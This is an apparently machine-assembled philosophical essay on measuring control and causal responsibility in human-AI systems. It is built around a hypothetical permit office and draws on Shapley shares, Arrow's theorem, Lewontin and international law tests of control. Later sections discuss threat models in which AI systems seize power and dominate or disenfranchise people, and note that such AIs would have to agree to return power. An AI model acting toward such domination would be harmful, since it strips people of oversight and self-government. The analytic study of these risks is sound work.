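Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a structural causal model, a set of equations that describes how each part of a system depends on the others. With such a model they can compare a joint human-AI system with people working alone. The blame for introducing the AI is the increase in the probability of an unwanted outcome:

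blame = max{0, P(unwanted outcome with the AI) − P(unwanted outcome without it)}

If the AI makes mistakes less likely, the blame is zero. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also allow the blame to be reduced when the AI saves money or time.

For the permit office, the blame depends on how many of the 40 results that would change without the AI are mistakes it caused and how many are mistakes it prevented. If the AI caused 25 mistakes and prevented 15, the blame is 0.10. If it caused all 40 changes for the worse, the blame is 0.40, and if it prevented at least as many mistakes as it caused, the blame is zero. This measures the policy of using the AI and doesn't directly measure how much the official contributed.

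Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also assign responsibility for individual mistakes. They tested this on chest X-rays, using a weaker AI model that diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to a stronger model, which stood in for a human doctor. Of the 158 mistakes they report, 73 were avoidable, meaning the stronger model working alone would not have made them. The other 85 were inevitable, because the stronger model would have made them too. The weaker model had passed on only 2 of these 85 cases.

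Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold the human responsible for those 2 mistakes. They hold the AI, and the designers of the system it uses to ask for help, responsible for the other 156. However, in 83 of those 156, asking for help would not have changed the result. They acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, and explain that they are applying a standard for how a responsible AI should behave. Their division of responsibility is therefore partly a judgement about what the AI ought to have done, and an auditor who wants to know what made a difference should not read it as a causal measurement.

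Their categories also fit the permit office poorly. They are based on the assumption that the main danger is an AI that fails to ask for help, but in the permit office every file goes to the official. The official could still make an avoidable mistake because the AI left out the flood map.

### Which groups can settle a choice

The measures so far concern one system or one event. Moon and Boudreaux want to track how people's power to decide changes across many institutions. They borrow their mathematics from social choice theory, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as the study of how to combine voters' conflicting preferences into a collective decision.

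A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. It is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

In a hypothetical planning committee, three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, decide by majority vote. Any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition. If the town gives Cleo's seat to an AI system, only one of the three minimal coalitions, Ana and Ben, consists entirely of people. If a second AI takes Ben's seat, none does, and the two AIs can outvote Ana. The minimal coalitions have two members throughout, so their size alone doesn't reflect these changes.

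Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, as when the town abolishes seats and leaves everything to automatic rules. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. Replacing Cleo with an AI does both. The third way is agenda control, the filtering of options described earlier. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas. A rule that every decisive coalition on the committee must include a person would stop the two AIs from outvoting Ana, but they could still choose which applications she sees.

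In the permit office, the official alone is the only minimal decisive coalition, because the official has the final say. This would still be true if the official followed the AI in every case, or if the AI showed the official only one sentence from each file. Counting coalitions measures who has the power to settle a choice, and it gives the official the whole share here, compared with at most 0.47 under the information share.

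Boudreaux therefore suggested to RAND that people also track trends in how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. A fall in overrides could have more than one cause. If the permit official's override rate drops from 10% to 1%, the AI may have improved, or the official may have stopped checking.

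### The end state of the coalition model

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They propose measuring how far institutions are from this state, which they associate with irreversible loss of human agency.

The permit office fits this description on a small scale, since one official settles every application. A country ruled by a human dictator would fit it too. The formal condition shows that power is concentrated, but we also need to know who is in the coalition to tell whether people have lost it. Boudreaux has AI systems in mind and gives three reasons people might not recover their power: the AIs would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

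None of these reasons follows from the shape of the coalition alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents effective human agency at a given time as a number from 0 to 1, though only as conceptual shorthand. It treats permanence separately, counting a loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of restoring their influence. Two towns could therefore both be at zero today, while one still employs officials who know how to decide applications without the AI.

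Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. The permit office could do this by switching off the AI for a week and counting how many files its officials can decide and how many of those decisions hold up on appeal.

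## Can a joint result be divided into a human part and an AI part?

The permit official's information share of 0.47 leaves 0.53 for the AI only if the results form a total that splits into two parts, with no remainder or overlap. Some joint results do split this way, but others may not, even for someone who knows exactly how they came about.

### When contributions add up

Sober (1994), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This question has an answer in classical physics because each force produces its own part of the acceleration and the parts add up. Suppose both forces pull the same way, and gravity alone would produce an acceleration of 3 and electricity alone 2. Together they produce 5. Removing gravity lowers the acceleration by 3, whether or not the electrical force is present. So gravity's contribution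 and the difference it makes are both 3, and Sober observes that asking about one seems interchangeable with asking about the other in this case.

Some work that people share with AI can be divided by counting. If an official decides 60 applications and a program decides another 40 unaided, the shares are 60 and 40. Even philosophers who deny that causation comes in degrees could accept this count.

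### When causes interact

The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, compares two ways for two men to build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one only mixes mortar for the other, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce a single event, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of the event each one produced. He was thinking of genes and environment, which both affect a man's height, though no particular number of inches comes from his genes.

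Suppose a team of people and an AI system produces something whose value depends on who takes part:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the people | 0 | 20 |
| With the people | 10 | 100 |

Removing the people from the full team would lose 80, and removing the AI would lose 90. These losses sum to 170, although the team produced only 100. Working separately, the people and the AI would produce a total of 30, so the other 70 can't be credited to either one. The people add 10 without the AI and 80 with it, so no single number measures their contribution, unlike gravity's 3, which did not depend on the electrical force.

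Real teams may gain much less from working together. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with a language model scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two working alone.

The losses can also add up to less than the total. In the permit office, 10 of the 100 results would change without the official and 40 without the AI. So in at least 50 files, removing either one alone would have changed nothing, because the other would have reached the same decision.

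Biologists often avoid the problem by using a statistical method called analysis of variance. They ask how much of the variation in height across a field goes with differences in genes, instead of how much of one plant's height comes from its genes. Lewontin objects that this is a different question, and that the answer depends on which plants and conditions are in the field. If all the plants have the same genes, none of the variation is genetic, however much genes matter to growth. He says the method reveals what each cause does only if the effects of genes and environment simply add up, as the two forces do.

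The information share has a similar weakness because it also measures variation. If an AI recommended "grant" for every file, the official's share would be 1, since a recommendation that never changes doesn't help predict which files the official will grant. The share would be 1 even if the constant encouragement had made the official far more lenient.

### The Shapley rule

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group produces together. We imagine the parties joining one at a time, credit each with whatever its arrival adds, and average over every possible order of joining. For the team, this gives:

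| Order of joining | People add | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| People first, then the AI | 10 | 90 |
| AI first, then the people | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 55 |

Each party gets what it could produce alone, plus half of the 70 that they produce only together. For any number of parties n, the share of party i is

share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what S would produce. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

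*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) lists four conditions that researchers usually ask of a fair division, and only the Shapley rule meets all four. The shares must sum to the total. A party that never adds anything must get nothing. Two parties that always add the same amount must get equal shares. If the group produces two results, a party's share of both together must equal the sum of its shares of each.

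Neither this theorem nor the four results stipulated in the team's table show that 45 of the 100 really came from the people. The condition that shares must sum to the total assumes that the result divides completely, which is what Lewontin denies. Doron-Arad and Mossel also find the condition about two results harder to defend than the first two. Without that condition, other rules become possible. One splits the total equally among all parties that can add anything, which gives people and AI 50 each. Another divides it in proportion to one plus what each could produce alone, which gives people 34 and AI 66.

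Very different teams can also get the same shares. If people alone produced 45, the AI alone produced 55, and both together produced 100, the Shapley rule would again give 45 and 55. Either party could leave that team without affecting what the other produced, whereas losing either party would ruin the original team's result.

The shares also depend on which parties we count. Suppose we count the electricity supply as a third party. The AI can do nothing without it, but the people can do as much without it as they could alone before. The Shapley rule then gives the people, the AI and the electricity supply a third of the 100 each. The people's share falls from 45 to 33, although nothing about the team has changed. The electricity supply gets a third even though it has no goals and controls nothing, so a share of a result is not a share of control either.

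Fairness could still be a good reason to adopt the rule for sharing a bonus, but it is a worse reason if the aim is to encourage good work. Suppose a programmer can either write a poor version of a feature herself, worth 1, or use a colleague's library that does the entire job, worth 100. Under the Shapley rule, she gets 1 if she writes it herself and 0 if she uses the library. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that any rule meeting the fairness conditions can reward the worse choice, even if they relax the condition about two results. By the same reasoning, an official paid by Shapley share could have an incentive to ignore a good AI system.

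### Compared with what?

Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, thinks we can measure a cause's effect in a single case without dividing the outcome among its causes. The effect is the actual outcome minus the outcome we would get if a stated alternative replaced the cause and everything else stayed the same. In the team example, the people's effect compared with no people is 80, and the AI's effect compared with no AI is 90. Northcott would accept both figures, even though they add up to 170 and removing both parties would lose only 100. He calls it a mistake to think of credit as a fixed pie, because an outcome can have several causes with large effects, or none.

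Northcott disagrees with Lewontin less than it may seem. Lewontin denies that 80 of the 100 belongs to the people, and Northcott says only what would have happened without them.

Northcott's measure also doesn't depend on how much effort each side put in. He assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone at Waterloo. Each army's presence, compared with its absence, therefore had the same effect on whether Napoleon lost, and this would still be true if the British had brought ten times as many men. Similarly, people who spend a week on a report don't necessarily make more difference to it than an AI that spends a minute.

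Another proposal is to give people 10, the AI 20, and the cooperation between them 70. Northcott rejects this because the amount left for cooperation depends on which causes we list. If we also list the electricity supply, the AI can do nothing alone, so its amount falls from 20 to 0 and the amount for cooperation rises from 70 to 90.

Northcott's figures do depend on the alternative. He points out that the difference a substitute makes to a sports team depends on which player leaves the field. For our team, suppose average replacements for the people would bring the result down to 60, while an average replacement for the AI would bring it down only to 95. Then:

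| | Compared with nothing | Compared with an average replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Difference the people make | 80 | 40 |
| Difference the AI makes | 90 | 5 |

The AI makes more difference than the people if we compare each party with having nothing in its place, but less if we compare each with a replacement. This could easily happen where skilled people are hard to find and several AI systems are about equally good.

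Suppose also that the team would produce 55 with both replacements. The actual team then does 45 better than an average one, which is the sum of 40 and 5. So the team's lead over an average team can be divided into a human part and an AI part, even though its whole output can't.

Sober had concluded that different sciences understand the problem of apportioning responsibility differently. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, uses the same idea to reply that the sciences can use one formula and choose different alternatives for comparison. He imagines a corn plant that grows to 145 cm with expensive genes and the best fertiliser. The genes make a difference of 145 cm compared with no genes at all, and so does the fertiliser compared with an environment in which nothing grows. A farmer choosing what to buy needs to compare them with the average of the other seeds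 and fertilisers on sale, and by that comparison the genes make a difference of 7.5 cm and the fertiliser 45 cm.

The Shapley rule also needs a baseline for comparison. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the rule to find which agents' actions led to a disaster, and measures how far those actions raised the risk above a "safe baseline". A different baseline could give different shares. In the inventory experiment, the baseline was people who had the output of a conventional algorithm but not the language model.

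Even a stated alternative may be unclear. "Without the AI" could mean that the system is down on Monday morning, or that the company never bought it and hired three more people instead. Northcott and Sober agree that if what would have happened otherwise is vague, the size of the effect is vague too. Choosing one reading would remove the ambiguity, but there might still be no definite fact about how good the three extra employees would have been.

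### Dividing one outcome that has already happened

Courts sometimes have to divide responsibility for a single harm. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, consider a worker who smoked, breathed in asbestos and developed lung cancer. They use the following risks of lung cancer:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
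| Non-smoker | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.51% |

Nobody can observe what would have happened to this worker with only one exposure. But if neither exposure ever prevents cancer, there are five possibilities. The worker would have developed cancer only with both exposures, with either one, whenever he smoked, whenever he breathed in asbestos, or regardless of exposure. Luo and colleagues set a division of responsibility for each possibility, then average the divisions, weighted by how probable each possibility is.

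The default rule assigns all the responsibility to a cause that acted alone and splits it equally between two causes that were both active. If the worker would have developed cancer anyway, neither exposure is responsible. This assigns 51.8% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos, and 2.7% to background factors.

We can apply the method to the team by reading the figures in its table as percentage chances that a project succeeds. Given that the project succeeded with both parties, the people's share is (100 + 10 − 20 − 0) / (2 × 100), or 45%, and the AI's is 55%. These are the Shapley shares again. The four chances and the method's assumptions also imply that between 70% and 80% of such successes needed both parties. But the default rule stipulates that these successes, which Lewontin considered indivisible, are split in half.

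Luo and colleagues show how much the division of responsibility depends on the rule used. For the same medical data, a rule that treats an employer's negligence as worse than smoking assigns 56–57% of the responsibility to asbestos and 40–41% to smoking, while a rule with the opposite weighting assigns 61–62% to smoking. They say that choosing a rule requires judgement about the particular case, and they don't try to settle how people should choose.

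They also mention a cruder rule from online advertising, where companies often give all the credit for a sale to the last advert the customer clicked, even though an earlier one may have made the customer more responsive. Crediting the permit official with all 100 results just because the official signs last would be a similar mistake, though the official, unlike an advert, can refuse.

Besides a rule, the method needs three assumptions that may fail for people and AI. The first is that neither factor ever prevents the outcome, but the AI in the permit office could cause some mistakes and prevent others. The second is that nothing distorts the comparison between cases. If managers give the AI only easy projects when it works alone, its success rate on them doesn't show how it would do on the rest. The third is that neither factor affects the other, which becomes less plausible the longer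 people and an AI system work together.

### When each side shapes the other's aims

Suppose the permit official at first wants to allow 20% of tall houses, and the AI recommends allowing 60%. Every year the office retrains the AI on the official's decisions, and the official gets used to the AI's recommendations, so each moves a quarter of the way towards the other. Their standards are 30% and 50% after one year, 35% and 45% after two, and eventually both settle at 40%.

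If the office switches the AI off at that point, the official keeps allowing 40%, so the AI now makes no difference. If the office had never installed the AI, the official would still be allowing 20%, so the AI made a difference of 20 percentage points. Both answers are correct, but they compare the present with different alternatives.

The office can't easily test the two standards separately either. It could hire a new official who wants to allow only 10%, but the official and the AI would start adapting to each other. Northcott (2006) says that we can determine the effect of one input only if the causal system stays stable when we change that input. Here, a change in either standard soon changes the other.

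Lewontin describes a similar problem in genetics. A plant or animal's genes can influence its environment, as when heat-sensitive animals seek cooler places. A person's genes can also influence their environment through other people's reactions. For example, genes affect skin colour, and employers may discriminate by skin colour, which lowers income. The standard analysis would record economic success as heritable and leave out the employers' part in it.

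Some questions can still be answered when people and AI influence each other. Bourrat argues in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* that a model of how causes affect each other can give the effect of a particular intervention, even when the causes interact or vary together. In the permit office, the final standard is the average of the two starting standards, so raising either one by 10 points would raise the final standard by 5. The starting standards therefore matter equally, even though the later ones can't be separated.

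That answer depends on how far back we look. The AI's original 60% may have come from training on the decisions of earlier officials, and the official may have learned the job from textbooks that an AI system helped to write. To divide the final standard into a human part and an AI part, an auditor has to choose a starting point and decide whether the earlier officials' influence counts as human.

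This matters for control as well as credit. The official now wants to allow 40% of tall houses and reliably does so, which looks like a lot of control if we only count successes. Someone who thinks control includes setting one's own goals may want to know how the official came to want 40%.

### Which questions about shares have answers

The question "What would this team produce without the AI?" has an answer if we specify what would replace the AI and starting when, and if there is a fact about what would then have happened. The same is true of "How often did success need both parties?", although the data may only narrow the answer to a range. We don't need a view about fairness to answer either question.

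The question "How much of the result did the people produce?" has an answer of this kind when the contributions add up. When they don't, more data about the team won't settle the question, because it is incomplete until someone chooses the alternatives, the list of parties, and a rule for what the parties produce only together. Their purpose can guide these choices. A company sharing out a bonus needs shares that sum to the whole, while a company that may cancel its AI subscription only needs to know that it would lose 90.

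An auditor would therefore do better to publish the four results (0, 10, 20 and 100) than the shares of 45 and 55, because readers can calculate the shares from the results but not the reverse.

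## What follows when tests of control disagree?

An auditor who publishes every figure about the permit office may still hear someone ask who controls the permits. Four tests give these answers:

| Test | Facts | Who controls the permits? |
|---|---|---|
| Final say | The official can grant or refuse any application | The official |
| Difference-making | 40 results would change without the AI, and 10 without the official | The AI |
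| Selection of facts | The AI chooses what the official reads | The AI |
| Information share | The official's share is at most 0.47 | Mixed |

The last answer is mixed because 0.47 is close to a half, though it is only an upper limit.

Two of the tests probably overlap. The AI's selection of facts may largely explain why 40 results would change without the AI, so an auditor who counts both tests in the AI's favour may be counting the same influence twice.

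### Four responses

Tests of control might disagree because only one is right and the others are rough guides at best. When two thermometers disagree, people conclude that at least one is wrong, not that the room has no temperature. Some tests of control also give answers that are hard to believe. An official who sees one sentence of each file has complete control if the test is final say, and an official who tosses a coin has complete control if the test is the information share. The definition of control as an ability to set and achieve goals avoids both answers, so it might be the right test. However, it applies only to a stated goal, and the question "Who controls the permits?" doesn't state one.

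Another response is that the tests answer different questions. Final say is about who can stop a permit, and difference-making is about how the results would change if one party left. Both answers can be true, as one suitcase can be the heaviest and another the largest. This would explain why someone who knows all four answers seems to have nothing left to find out. But people argue about which test should matter when a law requires human control, and they seem to be disagreeing about the same question.

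A third response is that the right test depends on the purpose of the question. An applicant who wants the office to reverse a refusal needs to find whoever has the final say. A manager who may cancel the AI subscription needs to know what difference the AI makes, and a journalist who wonders why no file mentions trees needs to know who selects the facts. People use many words this way. A basketball coach and a primary school teacher can apply different standards for "tall" without either being mistaken. But more than one test may suit a purpose, and people can choose a purpose to get the answer they want. For example, an office that wants to reassure the public will probably talk about the final say.

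Finally, one could say that control is indeterminate when the tests conflict. What a word means depends on how people use it. If people use "control" in ways that support several tests and rank none of them first, it is hard to see what else could make one test correct. There would still be a fact about who has control whenever all the tests agree, as they would for an official who reads every file in full, has the final say and changes most of the results. This indeterminacy differs from a borderline case, in which a single test gives no clear result. But whether a case is indeterminate depends on which tests are legitimate. If "who prints the letter" also counted as a test of control, almost every case would be indeterminate.

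The second and fourth responses are easy to confuse because people who accept them can agree on everything in the table. They disagree about whether "Who controls the permits?" is an incomplete question or a complete question with no answer.

### Rival measures of a cause

Combining the tests into one overall verdict may seem simpler. Philosophers have debated a similar proposal about causes. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) ask whether one cause of a particular event can be more of a cause than another. They find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is across a population, but that is not a claim about any one patient.

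Philosophers who think that causation comes in degrees have proposed many ways to measure it:

| Basis | One cause is more of a cause than another if |
|---|---|
| Necessity | the effect depended more on it |
| Sufficiency | it came closer to being enough for the effect |
| Time | it happened closer to the effect |
| Quantity transferred | it passed on more of something, such as energy |
| Parallel routes | it was part of more of the ways in which the effect came about |
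| Possible situations | it causes the effect in more of them |
| Causal power | it has a stronger tendency to produce the effect |

These measures can disagree about the same event. Suppose lightning strikes a tree and starts a forest fire. A fire could not have started without oxygen, but one might well have started without the lightning, because a careless smoker was nearby. So oxygen was more necessary than the lightning. But forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn, so the lightning came much closer to being sufficient.

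The tests also disagree in the permit office. If we go by time, the official is more of a cause of each permit, because the official signs last. If we go by necessity, the AI is more of a cause of the 100 results, because it was necessary for 40 of them and the official for 10.

### Cutting out the middleman

Some philosophers argue that causation must come in degrees because responsibility does. For example, if a driver who is texting collides with a careful driver, we blame the texting driver more, and this might be because he was more of a cause of the crash.

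Baron and colleagues reply that we can explain such judgements without degrees of causation. In an example from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, several people each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of one person's liquid ends up in the lake, but all except a drop of another's evaporates. The first person is more to blame, and we can explain this by saying that he caused more pollution, without adding that he was more of a cause of the pollution.

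A harder case is a company that goes bankrupt after one director's mild negligence costs it a million dollars and another's outrageous negligence costs it a hundred thousand. If the second director seems more liable, the amount of damage can't be the reason, but the degree of negligence could be.

Baron and colleagues call their general strategy "cutting out the middleman". Anyone who says that x was more of a cause than y must be able to give a reason, such as that the outcome depended more on x. That reason can explain the difference in responsibility directly, without the claim that x was more of a cause.

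They acknowledge the objection that if causation can be defined in terms of what would have happened otherwise, the same strategy would let us do without causation altogether. They answer that the strategy shows only that we *can* do without degrees of causation, and that they need a further argument to show that we should.

In the permit office, an auditor using this strategy can report that the official may refuse any application and that 40 results would change without the AI, but leave out the claim that either has more control overall. The auditor can still report some degrees of control. For example, the official's rate of refusing flood-plain sites measures control over one goal and doesn't depend on an overall comparison with the AI.

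### The co-authors

Baron and colleagues use the writing of their own paper as an example. Suppose author A had the guiding idea but did almost no work. Author B put in the most hours, but on tasks that someone else could have done, such as compiling the bibliography. Author C wrote most of the words.

The paper might not exist without A, so A scores highest for necessity. B may score highest for sufficiency, and C scores highest if we count words. Baron and colleagues think the question of which measure gives the real degree of causation has no sensible answer. If someone asks who contributed more, we need to know which measure they mean, and "more causing" doesn't specify one.

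Each measure can still matter for some purpose. A's coauthors may be most grateful to A for the idea, and also think that A should do the rewriting because A has done so little work. This supports both the view that different tests answer different questions and the view that the right test depends on the purpose.

Alex Kaiserman, another philosopher, accepts that "more of a cause" can refer to several measures, and that one is better than another only for particular uses. Baron and colleagues ask why all of them should count as measures of *causation*. One could reply that each measures a different kind of causation, but Baron and colleagues consider this far more radical than existing views, such as Ned Hall's proposal that there are two kinds.

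The same objection seems weaker for control. Military writers and engineers already use the word for different things, so it would be less surprising if there were several kinds of control.

### The Argument from Aggregation

Someone could also reply that causation has many dimensions, and that its overall degree combines them all. Baron and colleagues answer with what they call the Argument from Aggregation:

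- **A1.** Overall degrees of causation must give a single combined ranking of an event's causes.
- **A2.** Whether one thing is "overall no less a cause" than another depends on many underlying dimensions.
- **A3.** No method of combining these dimensions into a ranking can meet all the conditions that it plausibly should.
- **A4.** So "overall no less a cause" does not express a single combined ranking. (This follows from A2 and A3.)
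- **C.** So nothing can do the job of degrees of causation, and there are no degrees of causation. (This follows from A1 and A4.)

They defend A1 by appealing to what degrees of causation are for. If the person who was more of a cause deserves the greater punishment, we need to know who was more of a cause overall. The ranking must therefore be complete, covering every pair of causes. It must also be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as much of a cause as y, and y as z, then x is at least as much of a cause as z.

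For A2 they compare causation with health. One person may have better blood pressure and worse cholesterol than another, and "healthier" depends on both.

A3 relies on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow studied how to combine voters' rankings of candidates into one social ranking, and proved that no method can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Baron and colleagues replace the voters with dimensions and the candidates with causes:

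- **Unrestricted Domain.** The method must work for any pattern of underlying rankings. Baron and colleagues say that the proof also works with a narrower range of patterns, and that if we exclude some patterns, the causes in those cases get no overall ranking.
- **Weak Pareto.** If x is ahead of y on every dimension, x must be ahead overall. Otherwise the method would not be combining the dimensions at all.
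- **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives.** The overall order of x and y must depend only on how x and y do on each dimension, and not on any third thing.
- **No Dictator.** No single dimension may always decide the result. If one did, we could measure that dimension and ignore the rest.

The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose that three out of five tests of control rank the official first, the AI second and the developer of the AI third. The other two rank the AI first, the developer second and the official third. If we give two points for each first place and one for each second place, the AI beats the official by 7 to 6. But if we leave the developer out, the official beats the AI on three tests out of five. So with this points system, including the developer changes whether the official or the AI has more control, even though every test still ranks those two in the same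 order.

Baron and colleagues think the most natural response is to give up completeness and accept that some pairs of causes have no overall order. But we couldn't use an incomplete ranking to assign responsibility in every case, so they conclude that it couldn't do what degrees of causation are meant to do. They add that their argument shows only that implying degrees is no reason to prefer a theory of causation, not that a theory that implies them is false.

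Their argument might seem to rule out degrees of responsibility too. They reply that responsibility comes in legal, moral and other kinds, which people don't usually combine. This reply seems incomplete, because a single kind can also have several dimensions. A court deciding which of the two directors is more liable may have to weigh the negligence of one against the damage done by the other.

The argument's conclusion is also harder to reach for control. The definition of control doesn't require a complete ranking of everyone who has some, and officials whose control can't be compared can still each gain or lose it. If we apply A2 and A3 to control, we can conclude at most that there is no complete overall ranking, not that control has no degrees.

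### Three parties in a circle

The simplest way to combine tests is to let the majority decide. The permit office shows how this can fail if we include the developer as a third party:

| Test | Most control | Second | Least control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say on a file | Official | AI | Developer |
| Selection of facts | AI | Developer | Official |
| Power to change the criteria | Developer | Official | AI |

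These rankings are plausible. The official decides each file, the office would follow the AI's recommendation if the official were absent, and the developer never deals with individual files. The AI selects the facts that the official reads, using criteria that the developer wrote. The developer can rewrite those criteria and the official can ask for changes, but the AI can do neither.

The official is ahead of the AI on two of the three tests, the AI is ahead of the developer on two, and the developer is ahead of the official on two. These majority verdicts form a cycle in which each party loses to another, so we can't use them to determine who has the most control. The points system doesn't help either, because each party gets three points.

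If all three tests ranked the parties in the same order, the majority would too, and there would be no circle like this. But an auditor who relies on majorities is not guaranteed to get a ranking.

### Two parties and an odd number of tests

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three things to rank. With just the official and the AI, no circle is possible. If an odd number of equally weighted tests each pick one party, one party always has a majority. Deciding by majority also meets all four of Arrow's conditions, so A3 is false for two parties.

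The majority depends on which tests we count, however:

| Tests counted | Official | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Final say, difference-making, selection of facts | 1 | 2 |
| Final say, difference-making, power to revoke a permit later | 2 | 1 |
| All four of these, plus power to demand the full file | 3 | 2 |

The last two rows assume that the official can revoke permits and demand full files. The facts about the office are the same in every row, and none of the tests is unreasonable. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing which tests to list. They could also split one test into two, for example by counting the power to grant and the power to refuse separately.

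Equal weights are also hard to justify. If selection of facts largely explains the difference that the AI makes, those two tests should arguably count for less than two full votes. The information share doesn't clearly point to either party, so it is unclear how to count it.

Counting votes also leaves out the margin of each win. The AI gets one vote from the difference-making test whether it wins by 40 to 10 or by 26 to 25. Arrow's theorem likewise assumes we have only rankings. If all the tests measured control in the same unit, we could add up the amounts, even for three parties. But nobody has a rate for converting the power to refuse an application into a number of changed permits, and choosing one would raise the problem of weights again.

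So we can always get a majority verdict about the official and the AI, but to defend it we need a reason for choosing and weighting the tests as we did. Our purpose in asking the question might give us that reason, but if it does, it may well point to a single test, which would make a vote unnecessary.

### Three ways for people to lose power

The alternative is to keep the tests' results separate. Bales does this in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, which discusses the fear that AI systems could seize power from humanity and distinguishes three ways people could lose it.

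Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. (Moon and Boudreaux used "human disenfranchisement" more narrowly, for a fall in the number of people who take part in decisions.)

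These distinctions rest on two notions of power. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over the players, but Bales does not think an honourable coach disempowers them, because they consent and the coach works for their benefit. Power *to* do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions. If AI systems dominate, they must dominate someone, but one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients become healthier.

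People therefore don't necessarily lose power when AI systems gain some. AI systems might gain power to do things, and only illegitimate power over others has to come at someone's expense. Bales thinks people could still lose out if, for example, AI systems gained power by taking resources people need.

The three kinds of loss can come apart:

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
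|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems become rich and employ people on good terms | Disputed | No | Not necessarily |
| AI systems take the resources people need, without giving anyone orders | Not necessarily | Yes | Probably |
| People keep running the Earth while AI systems shape the rest of the galaxy | No | No | Yes |

The first case is disputed because philosophers disagree about when power over someone is domination. If power that benefits people is not domination, a good employer does not dominate its workers. Bales thinks the power must also be exercised *for* their benefit, so on this view an AI system that hires people to pursue its own goals dominates them even if they benefit.

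In the last case, people might live well and govern themselves but have no say in most of what civilisation becomes. Bales doesn't fully settle whether this counts as disempowerment, because whether the word seems apt depends partly on whether the situation is bad. Giving three separate answers describes the situation better than going with the majority of the three columns. By two to one, the majority answer would be that people are in control, even though AI systems run nearly the whole galaxy.

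### When a court must choose one test

When tests of control disagree, courts sometimes have to settle on one answer because they have to decide whether someone is responsible. International courts have disagreed for decades about when a state controls an armed group well enough to be responsible for what the group does.

In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one of the main contra forces. It also found that, for at least one period, the contras could not have carried out their most important operations without American support. By the difference-making test, the United States would have had a great deal of control.

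The Court nevertheless held that even "preponderant or decisive" American participation did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. Responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. The Court treated the contras' dependence on American aid as a potential for control, and asked how far the United States had actually used that potential. This test is stricter than defining control as an ability, since people can have an ability they never use.

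The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY (1999), chose a different test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was still international after the Yugoslav army formally withdrew in May 1992, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting on behalf of Yugoslavia.

The appeal judges held that "overall control" is enough when a group has a military organisation. The state must not only pay for and equip the group but also help plan or coordinate its military activity, though it need not order particular acts. The judges reasoned that members of such a group normally obey its chain of command, and that a stricter test would let states escape responsibility by acting through armed groups. For lone individuals and unorganised groups, they kept a stricter test, which requires specific instructions or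 the state's public approval afterwards. They also recognised a third test, for people who in practice act as part of the state's structure. They found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army in 1992.

The question came up again in Bosnia's case over the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men in July 1995. In the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the judges first asked whether the Bosnian Serb forces were completely dependent on Yugoslavia, and found that they were not, partly because their leaders had some real independence. The judges then asked whether Yugoslavia had given instructions for the massacres or had effective control of the operations in which they took place, and found that Bosnia had not proved either.

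The judges refused to use overall control to decide responsibility. They said that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and that overall control would stretch the connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, calls overall control the broader test. That test would cover a state that helps an armed group plan its campaign but leaves the particular attacks to the group.

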